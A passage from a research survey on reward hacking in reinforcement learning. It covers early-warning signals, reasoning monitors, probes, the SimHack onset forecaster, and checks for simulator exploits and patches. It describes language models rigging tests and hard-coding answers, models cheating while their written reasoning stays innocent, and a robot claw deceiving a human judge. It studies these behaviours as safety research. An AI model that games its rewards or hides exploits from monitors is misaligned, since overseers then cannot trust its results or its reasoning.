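In several of the language-model runs, a measurable change came before the exploit took over. In one experiment, self-praise appeared in answers hundreds of steps before it spread. In another, the clean reward began to fall about 60 steps before cheating counted as established. It is hard to tell whether these changes could have served as warnings, because anyone who knows when the exploit took over can search the logs for an earlier change.

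A fair test of a precursor has four conditions:

- Researchers could have measured it at the time, without data from later in the run.
- It changed before takeover.
- It did not appear in runs that found no exploit.
- The researchers chose the signal and its threshold before they knew the result.

The choice of signal matters because a run that logs many quantities will probably include one that rises shortly before takeover by coincidence. If it logs 50 unrelated quantities and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent.

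Hardly any published episode meets all four conditions. Evidence from uneventful runs is the scarcest, because researchers seldom publish them.

### Scores, behaviour and logs

| Signal | Timing | Evidence and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Coincides | It rises as the exploit spreads, and the StarCraft team took the rise for normal learning |
| Best score | Leads | It can spike at the first occurrence, but only if the exploit scores far above ordinary play |
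| Spread of scores | Mostly coincides | It peaks in the middle of takeover |
| Behavioural statistics | Mostly coincide | Box movement rose only slightly when hide-and-seek agents began to surf |
| Episode length | Coincides | It collapsed as a coding agent learned to submit invalid fixes, but also fell in a healthy run |
| First rare occurrences in logs | Lead, sometimes by 400 steps | Someone has to know what to look for |
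| Gap between proxy and clean reward | Leads or coincides | It also widens when a weak test accepts honest mistakes |
| Written reasoning | Often explains afterwards | Early exploits often come with innocent reasoning |

The reward gap can give a false alarm. It grew slowly throughout training even in the coding runs where EleutherAI could not get exploits to take over.

The spread of scores peaks late because the variance of a fixed bonus for the exploit is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of answers that earn it. That variance is largest when x is one half. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained a language model with one billion parameters to write short texts and secretly rewarded a particular word. In every run where the word took over, the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeoff, when the word's share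 had already been climbing for about 20 steps.

The early rise in the standard deviation could be a more useful warning than its peak. When 1 percent of answers use the exploit, the standard deviation of the hidden reward is already a fifth of its maximum, while the mean is at 1 percent of its maximum. But Prime Intellect could measure the hidden reward separately. In the total reward, ordinary differences between answers could easily mask such a small change.

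Chauhan (2025), in *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming*, reports that fluctuations in the exploit rate became more persistent before onset, but that this signal caught just a third of the takeovers when rewards were based only on the final answer.

Rare early occurrences are the most promising signal in the table. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

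| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that an exploit's rarity can slow its spread but not prevent it. The experiment supports this for exploits that the untrained model already produces about once in 600 answers. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would be a much harder test of this conclusion.

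The starting shares are also imprecise. For the three rarest words, they match counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 stories. A single occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004 to 0.9 percent, so a forecast based on it could be far off.

### Does the model's written reasoning give the exploit away?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that is about to cheat may describe how. Someone reading that reasoning could get a warning without knowing the exploit in advance.

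The model's reasoning gave the least warning early in training, when a warning would have been most useful. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, none of these words appeared in the reasoning for 35 of 56 successful exploits. At a later checkpoint, they were missing for only 32 of 192. The early exploits looked accidental, as though ordinary reasoning had happened to produce code that fooled the checker.

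Beigi and colleagues found a similar shift when they asked their coding model to assess a fixed set of exploits. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82 percent of them as correct solutions. By step 200, after the exploit had become dominant, its reasoning treated 14 percent as correct and described 74 percent as wrong.

Training can also make a model's reasoning a less reliable sign of its behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat while their reasoning still described solving the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small run that trained on the model's written reasoning. In that run, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent, which a monitor counting those terms would have recorded as an improvement,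 but the share of exploits that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

So written reasoning can confirm an exploit and help explain it, but its silence is poor evidence that no exploit is spreading.

### Testing for an exploit before it becomes common

Researchers can try to provoke an exploit instead of waiting for a model to mention one. EleutherAI did this by starting the model's reasoning with a few words from a copy of the model that the researchers had trained to cheat.

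The method, called importance sampling, corrects for how rarely the model would have written those words itself. Suppose an opening leads to an exploit in 10 percent of attempts, but the model would produce that opening only once in a million answers. That opening then adds one exploit per ten million answers to the estimated rate. Adding up the contributions of many openings gives an estimate for exploits too rare to count directly.

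At first, the method greatly underestimated the exploit rate, putting it at about 3 in a billion at the first checkpoint, when direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. The model reached most of its early exploits through innocent reasoning, which the chosen openings did not cover.

The trend was more useful than the level for predicting which types of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10 percent. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a type that passed that rate above one that didn't, so guessing would score 50 percent. With only the first few checkpoints, their method scored 100 percent, compared with 52 percent when another language model wrote the openings.

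This was an easy test, though, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits. The other eight came from models trained on unrelated material, so the method mostly had to tell which model was learning from examples of cheating. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether the method would work on an exploit that a model discovers for itself.

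Beigi and colleagues used a more direct probe during reinforcement learning. They showed the model known exploits and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it and why. Other language models graded the answers. The probe score was the share of exploits for which the model answered all three questions well.

The probe score reached 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the exploit rate reached its own threshold. The score also helped predict later exploit rates better than the current exploit rate alone. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 percent of answers were exploits, the exploit rate 20 steps later was 5 percent for those with low probe scores and 37 percent for those with high scores.

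This is the best evidence here of a signal that comes before takeover within a run, but it doesn't fully pass the test. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold "descriptive", meaning that it summarises the finished runs, although they report the same order for nearby values. The probe also gave what would count as a false alarm when they switched a run to the clean reward. The exploit rate fell to 3 percent, but the probe score stayed near 0.73. A high score seems to show that the model can recognise the exploit, which doesn't mean it is about to use it.

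Matching patterns also appeared in the model's internal activations a few steps before the probe score rose. But the researchers derived these patterns from the model at step 200, when the exploit had already taken over, so nobody could have used them as a warning during the same run. They might work as a warning on a later run of the same kind.

### Sharp falls as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, compared many agents of different abilities. They used simulators of highway traffic, a pandemic and the blood sugar of a patient with diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards across these four environments and kept a correct reward for each environment.

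The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, the clean reward fell as the networks got larger. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, a drop the researchers call a phase transition.

One of the abrupt cases involved a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, but larger networks stopped it on the ramp permanently.

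Stopping one car can raise the average speed, and so the proxy reward, even though that car's passengers never arrive. Suppose 20 cars all slow to 25 metres per second during a merge, so their average speed is 25. If one car instead stops and the other 19 continue at 30, the average rises to 28.5.

In the pandemic simulator, the proxy reward left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the clean reward fell because it included the political cost.

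Both cases come from badly designed scores rather than simulator faults. Pan and colleagues did find one real simulator bug, in Riverraid. They rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and some agents froze the plane at the start of the level, where it stayed safe while the game continued. No curve shows when those agents found the bug.

Each point on the phase-transition plots is a separate agent, and the horizontal axis is the size of its network. A sharp fall between two sizes could occur even if every agent changed slowly during training, so the plots are not evidence of sudden discoveries within a run. The researchers varied training time only in Riverraid, where the clean reward first rose with the proxy and later declined.

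The study also weakens the case for treating early disagreement between a proxy and the clean reward as a warning that the proxy is dangerous. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two in agents less than 1 percent of the way through training, and again in trained agents. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive both times, even where the clean reward later fell.

They therefore tried to detect exploits from the agents' actions. Each detector had access to a trusted agent with acceptable but not outstanding performance. It put the trusted agent in the situations that an unknown agent encountered and compared how likely each was to take each action. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance:

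distance = ½ × Σ(√p − √q)²

Here p and q are the two agents' probabilities for an action, and the sum runs over all actions. If the trusted agent brakes 10 percent of the time, the unknown agent brakes 90 percent of the time, and the only other action is accelerating, the distance is 0.4. The distance is 0 if the two agents behave identically. Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each agent's probabilities with the average of the two.

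The next table shows how often each detector ranked a problematic agent above an acceptable one. "Range" is how much the distance varied during a test.

| Task | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
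| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and guessing would score 50 percent. Picking the best detector for each task after seeing the results would give at least 71 percent on every task, so the signal has to be chosen in advance. The five tasks contained only 74 agents. The detectors also judged finished agents, so even a perfect score would not have shown that they could give advance warning.

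The later experiments with planted exploits track exploit use within a single run, which Pan and colleagues mostly did not do. Detectors have also started to examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour. For example, *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looks for exploits in a language model's gradients, because the model's reasoning can appear plausible even when the model cheats.

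The link between capability and exploits has become more complicated. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models exploit their rewards in more sophisticated ways. But in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Greater capability can make exploits easier to find, but developers can also train models not to use them.

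### Forecasting the onset before training starts

SimHack is a forecasting program meant to predict, before a training run begins, when an exploit will take over. Deng and colleagues developed and tested it on their runs with programming problems.

Its target is the onset step, t50. If H is the share of sampled answers at a given step that exploit the tests, then

t50 = the first step at which H ≥ 0.5

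If a run never reaches one half, Deng and colleagues set t50 to its last step. In most of their runs, the model could write its own test function, and they counted an answer as an exploit whenever that function was harmful, for example if it would accept a placeholder solution. This count includes failed attempts to cheat and correct programs with a rigged test. So t50 marks when a behaviour has spread, and the model may be earning little undeserved reward from it by then.

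SimHack may use three kinds of information:

- answers from the untrained model, 1,024 for each of 992 problems in the main set
- the planned training recipe, which includes the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem
- complete records of a few reference runs on the same pool of problems, which can use a smaller and cheaper model

It may not use any data from the run it is trying to predict, apart from those answers by the untrained model.

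The program doesn't simulate the language model itself. For each problem it stores only the probabilities that an answer will be correct, an exploit or something else. It then imitates training as follows:

1. It selects the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step.
2. It draws random outcomes for each problem from the current probabilities.
3. It compares each outcome's reward with the average for that problem and divides by the spread, as the real training algorithm does.
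4. It uses the results to update the probabilities for all problems, including those that were not in the batch.
5. It repeats this until the planned end of the run and records t50.

The update works on the logarithm of the odds. SimHack keeps an offset Δ for each problem and each of the two named behaviours, correct answers and exploits. It starts at zero and changes according to

new Δ = (1 + ηA) × Δ + ηb

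Here η follows the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and b adds a new push. A and b both depend on the outcomes in the latest batch, and the program learns from the reference runs how strongly an outcome on one problem affects the others. The full version also smooths successive updates. Suppose that 1 percent of answers to a problem are initially exploits, 9 percent are correct and 90 percent are neither. Raising the exploit offset to 4.5 would increase the share of exploits to about 48 percent.

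The outcomes are random, so each simulation gives a different onset. Deng and colleagues ran 100 simulations per recipe and used the distribution of onsets as the forecast.

In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. They had also run the larger model ten times under each recipe. For comparison, they used five of each recipe's ten runs to predict the other five, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

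| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

SimHack predicted the typical onset about twice as accurately as the median of five real runs did. This is possible because a median of five runs is noisy, while 100 simulations average out most of their randomness.

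The forecast was less impressive for early takeovers. The 20th percentile is the step by which a fifth of runs have reached their onset, so it matters most to someone deciding when to stop. The loss for this percentile penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. On that measure, SimHack did better than the real runs on four recipes, worse on three and equally well on one.

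Both methods had zero error on the recipe with a lower learning rate. Its runs probably never reached one half, so every median was the last step. Without this recipe, the average errors rise to 12.9 and 26.9 percent. But the case still counts in SimHack's favour, because it would mean the program correctly predicted a run without a takeover.

Deng and colleagues compared SimHack only with real runs, so their results don't show how much of its accuracy a simpler formula could match. SimHack also needs a lot of data. The reference runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, less than three full runs of the larger model would take. It also needs about a million answers from the untrained model, roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generates at the default settings.

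The starting model alone does not determine the onset, which also seems to depend on two training choices. Generating more answers per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because the model had more chances to produce a rare exploit. Starting with easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

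Prime Intellect found the same thing with its planted words. It kept the same model and rewarded word, "silver", and changed only how it scored the visible task. The word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when an answer had to pass every check, which the model almost never managed. It took 77 steps when the score was the average of seven checks, which let the model raise its score by doing the task better.

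The researchers also designed new problem orders, chose four that SimHack predicted would delay the exploit, and trained models on them. The exploit began 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the models solved 4.7 percent more problems legitimately before it began. This is stronger evidence than a fit to old data because the researchers made the predictions before training the models.

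SimHack can also identify which problems help an exploit to spread. In a second set of runs, the model could pass by satisfying only the examples printed in the problem. At the start, flawed programs that happened to pass these examples were fairly common, and programs with the example answers hard-coded were much rarer. The hard-coded programs eventually took over, so someone monitoring only the most common suspicious behaviour would have missed the one that spread. The problem that SimHack ranked as most influential had produced a program that returned the right answers for three specific grids and 0 for nearly everything else.

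### How much of the timing is chance?

SimHack's results suggest that researchers can estimate the distribution of when an exploit first appears, even if each first appearance is a lucky accident. But even a distribution that is known exactly can be too wide to predict much about a single run.

The width depends on how long the first success takes to occur. An exploit with probability p per attempt, in a run with N attempts per step, first occurs after about 1/(pN) steps. Most of Deng and colleagues' runs had 256 answers per step, so an exploit that starts at a probability of one in a thousand would occur about once every four steps. The timing of the first occurrence then hardly affects the onset, because most of the time before onset is spent reinforcing the exploit over many successes, whose random variations partly cancel out.

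If the onset consists of k independent waits of similar length, its standard deviation is the mean divided by √k. That is 25 percent of the mean for 16 waits and 100 percent for a single wait. In the earlier invented example, where the first hit takes 100 updates on average, it could therefore easily come at update 5 or update 300, even if we knew p exactly.

The real runs lie between these cases. The median onsets of two groups of five runs with the same recipe differed by about 27 percent on average, excluding the recipe without a takeover. If onsets followed a bell curve, this would imply a standard deviation of roughly 45 percent for individual runs. Even where forecasts work well, the onset of any one run remains quite uncertain.

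The jump in performance of the robot controllers that Smith and colleagues evolved looks more like the end of a single long wait, since restarts from the same generation took anywhere from 290 to more than 10,000 generations to reach it. The jump was a genuine improvement, not an exploit, but a search that finds an all-or-nothing exploit by mutation faces the same kind of wait.

A forecast can still be useful for a group of runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) notes that exploits emerge earlier in some runs than in others, and evaluates safeguards by the share of seeds in which the exploit prevails. A developer planning 20 runs could use such a share to estimate how many will need attention, though not which ones.

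The bigger obstacle for physics exploits is that nobody knows p beforehand. If n trial episodes contain no exploit, we can be about 95 percent confident that p is below 3/n. Hide-and-seek agents took about 380 million episodes to start surfing. To show in advance that the expected number of surfing episodes in that time was below one, the researchers would have needed more than a billion trial episodes without surfing. Even that would not have been enough, because the agents' chance of surfing changed as they learned to use ramps.

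SimHack avoids this problem because its exploits were known, a program could recognise them, and reference runs that took little compute showed how they spread. The hide-and-seek team could have trained smaller agents first, but it had no detector for surfing and no reason to build one. Researchers could make a similar forecast for a physics simulator if someone had already found the exploit, such as a known collision bug in a new version of the same environment.

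## How can a false jump be told from a real advance, and what happens after a patch?

An exploit that nobody predicted usually first appears as an unexplained jump in the score. Researchers then have to find out whether the agent has learned the task or found a fault. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because a single recording of the agent is often enough to tell.

### Watching the behaviour and counting the scores

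Watching an agent exposes exploits that look absurd, like the burning boat that circled a lagoon, but it works less well when the fault is too brief to see. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out. A video doesn't show what launched the can, because that happened between two frames.

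The agent can also learn to mislead the viewer. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot claw that a person judged by watching a screen. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be handling the object.

The next step is to plot the scores of individual episodes. The final Q\*bert network, for example, scored either almost a million or very little in each game. Two clusters suggest a trick that works only sometimes, whereas broad improvement tends to shift all the scores. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because an agent that plays as intended but only sometimes reaches a second level also produces two clusters, and an exploit that works reliably produces one.

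### Halving the time step

Integration error shrinks when the simulator takes smaller time steps, but a real skill should still work. For example, a policy might gain its speed by shaking a body part at ω = 20 under the explicit Euler method, which multiplies an energy that should stay constant by 1 + (ωh)² at each step of length h.

| Time step (seconds) | Steps per second | Energy after one second | Natural logarithm of the gain |
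|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 times the start | 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 7.3 times | 2.0 |
| 0.0025 | 400 | 2.7 times | 1.0 |
| 0.00125 | 800 | 1.6 times | 0.5 |

The logarithm of the gain halves each time the step is halved, so the whole gain disappears as the step approaches zero. A researcher who halved the step only once might conclude that the policy had passed, because a sevenfold gain remains.

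When the error is small, the score changes roughly in a straight line with the time step, and two runs are enough to estimate what an error-free simulator would give:

estimated score = 2 × (score at half the step) − (score at the full step)

A robot that travels 10 metres at the full step and 6 metres at half the step would really travel about 2 metres.

The policy has to keep acting at its old rate during this test. If it normally picks an action at every physics step, halving the length of that step would let it react twice as often, so each action should last for two of the new steps.

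Some faults don't shrink when the time step is shortened. The can flew out because the physics engine, PhysX, wrongly detected an overlap between it and the basket's thin wall. The false overlap was typically 21.5 millimetres, and PhysX removed it within one 4-millisecond step, which takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. If the false overlap stayed the same, a 2-millisecond step would double that speed. Missing limits, such as the lack of a rule against atoms sharing a position, don't depend on the time step.

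Zhou and colleagues therefore built SimuGuard, a tool that can change other settings too. It records every physics step, replays the episode exactly, and then replays the same motor commands with one setting changed. One policy failed 23 of 90 attempts to place the can, and the simulator threw the can out in 21 of those failures. When the researchers limited how fast PhysX could push overlapping objects apart, 18 of the failures became successes. Such a replay can identify a cause, but it only estimates how the policy would have performed, because the policy can't react to the changed events.

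### Checking energy and momentum

The energy of a simulated body should not rise by more than the work done on it. Zhou and colleagues use a cruder test based only on speeds. They flag an object if its top speed after touching something is more than 1.5 times the speed it would reach by falling the same distance, and the robot's own movement doesn't explain the difference. For example, a can that drops 20 centimetres reaches about 2 metres per second, and it would have to fall 25 metres to reach 22 metres per second.

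A momentum check can reveal faults that an energy check misses. If an energy check treated the force that moves hide-and-seek agents as coming from their own muscles, it would show no fault when a seeker surfs on a box. A momentum check would show that the seeker and box sped up without an outside push. However, it would also flag ordinary running, which relies on the same force.

Consistency checks play a similar role for simulators that are neural networks. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studied networks that predict how a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, will move. One check compares the predicted change in each joint's angle with the joint's predicted speed. It ranked some groups of simulators well by accuracy but failed as an alarm during a run.

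### A second engine, or the real machine

A policy that relies on a bug in one engine will often fail in another. Zhou and colleagues placed a can in a basket at 300 resting positions, with no robot present. PhysX threw the can out from 91 percent of them and MuJoCo from 5 percent. When they made MuJoCo's contacts respond faster, by cutting the time constant from 20 milliseconds to 8, MuJoCo's figure rose to 42 percent. Some of the difference between the engines therefore comes from their settings.

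A behavior can fail in a second engine even if it didn't exploit a bug in the first. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) points out that measurements used to match one simulator to a robot may not carry over to another. Success in both engines is good evidence against a bug in either one, but failure in the second needs more investigation.

In Singh's results, policies trained inside a neural simulator fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes in that simulator, but in all 80 episodes in a MuJoCo model of the robot. This difference doesn't prove that the policies had learned to exploit the network. The recording on which Singh trained new simulators contains no falls, so a network trained on it would probably predict too few falls for any policy.

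Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator. All of them predicted the robot's movement more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 still produced policies that failed. Singh did not test any of this on a real robot.

Testing a solution on hardware is the best way to rule out a simulator fault, but it doesn't show that the solution is acceptable. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again.

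### New starting conditions and a new judge

Changing the starting position, the masses or the friction exposes tricks that depend on exact conditions. But a legitimate skill may also fail this test if it is fragile, and a robust exploit, such as shuttling back and forth over an arrow, will pass.

An evaluator that wasn't used during the run can catch such robust exploits, provided it doesn't share the first evaluator's weakness. In a system called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model added comments listing skills that its puzzles didn't need, and the second included those skills in its labels. Another labeller given the same comments could easily have made the same mistake. Showing the labeller only the code fixed the problem.

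Scoring a behaviour known to be sound also helps. The robot benchmark includes scripted demonstrations with access to the exact position of every object. On the can task, 22 of these demonstrations failed, 16 of them with an ejection, which suggested that the simulator was at fault.

After Zhou and colleagues corrected a threshold in the engine's collision detection, the unchanged policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89. A jump after a software update may therefore come from the update itself rather than from learning or an exploit.

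### A result that looked impossible and was right

In March 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn set a program called Melvin to design experiments with entangled photons, whose properties are linked even when they are far apart. The program combined virtual versions of the equipment in his laboratory and calculated the resulting quantum state. If a pair of photons can be both red, both green or both blue, its entanglement has three dimensions. Krenn let Melvin use two crystals, each able to produce one such pair, so he expected a maximum of 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. When he came back a week later, Melvin had found a state with 10 dimensions.

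*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) reports that about 50,000 processor-hours of searching produced 21 types of entanglement, only one of which exceeded the supposed limit. A bug could have produced the same result. Halving a time step would not have helped rule one out, because Melvin, the search program, calculates with symbols and doesn't advance in steps.

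Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, spent several days working out what the design did. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In Melvin's design, the photons' paths lined up so that both pairs could come from the first crystal or both from the second, with no way to tell which. In quantum mechanics, the two possibilities combine, which provides an extra way to entangle the photons. The design relied on a technique from a 1991 experiment that Krenn had never heard of and had not put in the program's toolbox.

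The limit of 9 came from Krenn's assumption, not from physics. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016) sets out the general principle and credits the algorithm's output with the discovery. Kysela, Erhard and colleagues then tested the principle in the laboratory in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019), using up to three crystals, none of which produced entangled photons on its own. Their three main three-dimensional states matched the intended ones with an average fidelity of 87.5 percent, where 100 percent is a perfect match.

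Kysela and colleagues' experiment confirms the mechanism, but they did not build the 10-dimensional design, so the number 10 still rests on calculation. *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) reports the successful construction of another Melvin design, which is separate evidence that Melvin's calculations can be trusted.

Melvin and the search for carbon arrangements both broke limits that experts took for granted. Melvin's solution worked because of a known physical law, while the carbon solution worked only because the model lacked one. No one could have told the two cases apart from the scores alone.

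### Making a fault unprofitable

Researchers can also try to stop exploits from raising an agent's score, for example by adding noise to the simulation. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about 6 centimetres wide, at three levels of simulated noise. They did five runs per task at each level, then scored how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10.

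| Noise in the simulation | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Same as the real robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulation without noise, one controller circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it ran into things. When the simulated noise was doubled, evolution exploited it. One light-seeking controller moved forward only when random fluctuations pushed two sensor readings high enough. On the real robot, which had less noise, it mostly jittered from side to side. The researchers gave the scores themselves, so the averages are only a rough guide, but the two failures are clear.

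In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed a remedy in which the designer first lists the features of the world that the robot needs and models them roughly. Everything else in the simulation is an artefact and should vary randomly from trial to trial, so that controllers cannot rely on it as they can on noise that is present in every trial. The necessary features should also vary slightly, so that controllers can cope with errors in the model.

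A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose that honest behaviour scores H, and that an exploit scores E when it works and nothing when it fails. If it works in a share q of trials, its average score is qE, so it stops paying when

q < H / E

If honest play scores 60, the exploit scores 100 and a failed exploit scores nothing, the exploit has to fail in more than 40 percent of trials for honest play to score higher on average. That threshold rises to 99.2 percent when honest play scores 8,000 and the exploit a million, as in Q\*bert. Randomisation is therefore a poor defence against exploits that score far more than honest play, unless the designer also caps the score.

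Jakobi tested the method on a maze task in which a Khepera robot had to remember which side a light had come from and later turn that way. The simulation left out the maze's junction. It moved the robot from one straight corridor into another and randomised the sensor readings that the junction would have affected. One evolved controller succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot.

In a second experiment, a camera-equipped robot had to approach a triangle and ignore a square under flashing lights. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. Earlier controllers, evolved on the real robot, were about 80 percent reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lights. Jakobi also changed the type of network and the evolutionary algorithm, so noise may not explain all of the improvement.

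The main drawback is that the task becomes harder to learn. With the older algorithm and networks, repeated runs produced no reliable controller, and Jakobi warns that too much variation can stop evolution altogether. The designer also has to spot the artefacts, which can be subtle. An unnoticed artefact stays the same in every trial, so a controller can still exploit it.

Domain randomisation, now common in reinforcement learning, applies the same idea to friction, masses, delays and camera images. In 2018, OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to turn a block to requested positions. The median trial on the real hand had 13 successes in a row with randomisation and none without it. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 without it. The success counts measure transfer in general, because a policy can fail on a real robot without having exploited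 the simulator.

Another option is to limit what the agent can do. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) restricts a robotic fish's controller to a family of moderate swimming movements, for which the simple water model is reasonably accurate. The paper suggests that without such a limit, policies will exploit whatever the simulator gets wrong, but says that its experiments don't prove this. The limit also prevents the fish from discovering a good movement outside the family.

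*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) improves the simulator during training through a two-player game. One player searches for the policy whose predicted score differs most from its real score, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. This method searches directly for exploitable errors, but it needs real-world data to measure them.

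### What happens after a patch

Most researchers repair a fault when they find it, then train again. The clearest published sequence of patches comes from an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. The researchers wanted to prevent any mutation that made copying faster, so they tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved not to copy at all when they received the inputs used in the test.

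Lehman and colleagues' earlier collection reports that the researchers then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying, and one that skipped them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. The researchers stopped this by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

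Other sequences are shorter.

| Setting | Patch | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms | A rule against sharing a position | Another impossible arrangement |
| StarCraft | A corrected shield reward | Agents left the battlefield, though the accounts disagree about the order |
| Hide-and-seek | Walls and a penalty for leaving | Box surfing |
| Road Runner | A filter that blocked deadly moves | Deaths in a part of the screen the filter handled badly, then few deaths after retraining |
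| Tokamak | Removal of the auxiliary coils | Successful control, with no second exploit reported |
| ACES | Comments hidden from the labeller | No second exploit reported |

In these cases, a new exploit often replaced the patched one, but the table can't show how common this is in general. Most of the cases come from the two collections of anecdotes, and a second exploit makes a better story than a patch that worked. The table could also miss some replacements, since "none reported" may only mean that the researchers stopped looking.

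A patch removes one exploit and leaves the rewards for all the others unchanged. If playing as intended scores 60 and two exploits score 100 and 80, patching the first makes the second the highest-scoring option. This cycle ends when every remaining exploit scores less than playing as intended or is too rare for the run to find. A longer run or a better search method can then find one of the rare exploits and restart the cycle.

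An agent can also avoid an exploit that hasn't been patched. In Minecraft, an agent learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, which triggered the reward but left it with nothing to use. An agent that started with better basic skills did not do this. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger rewards that real tools led to later.

The number of possible exploits probably also matters. The tokamak team could remove a few coils from the agent's controls, but a program that writes code has far more options. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that its programs had altered their own inputs, returned the wrong types of number, and found the correct answer in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining after each exploit can't reliably prevent the next one. That seems right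 for systems like FunSearch, but the tokamak case suggests that a patch can be enough when the agent has few ways to act.

Patches can also hurt performance. When Zhou and colleagues kept the speed limit on separating objects in place throughout new episodes, one policy's success rate on a different basket task fell from 87.5 to 50 percent. Correcting the collision threshold worked better because it removed the false contacts, though one scripted demonstration on the can task still contained an ejection, down from 18.

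If training finds the easiest exploits first, each new one should take longer to appear than the last. No known published sequence of exploits records those waiting times, so the idea remains untested.
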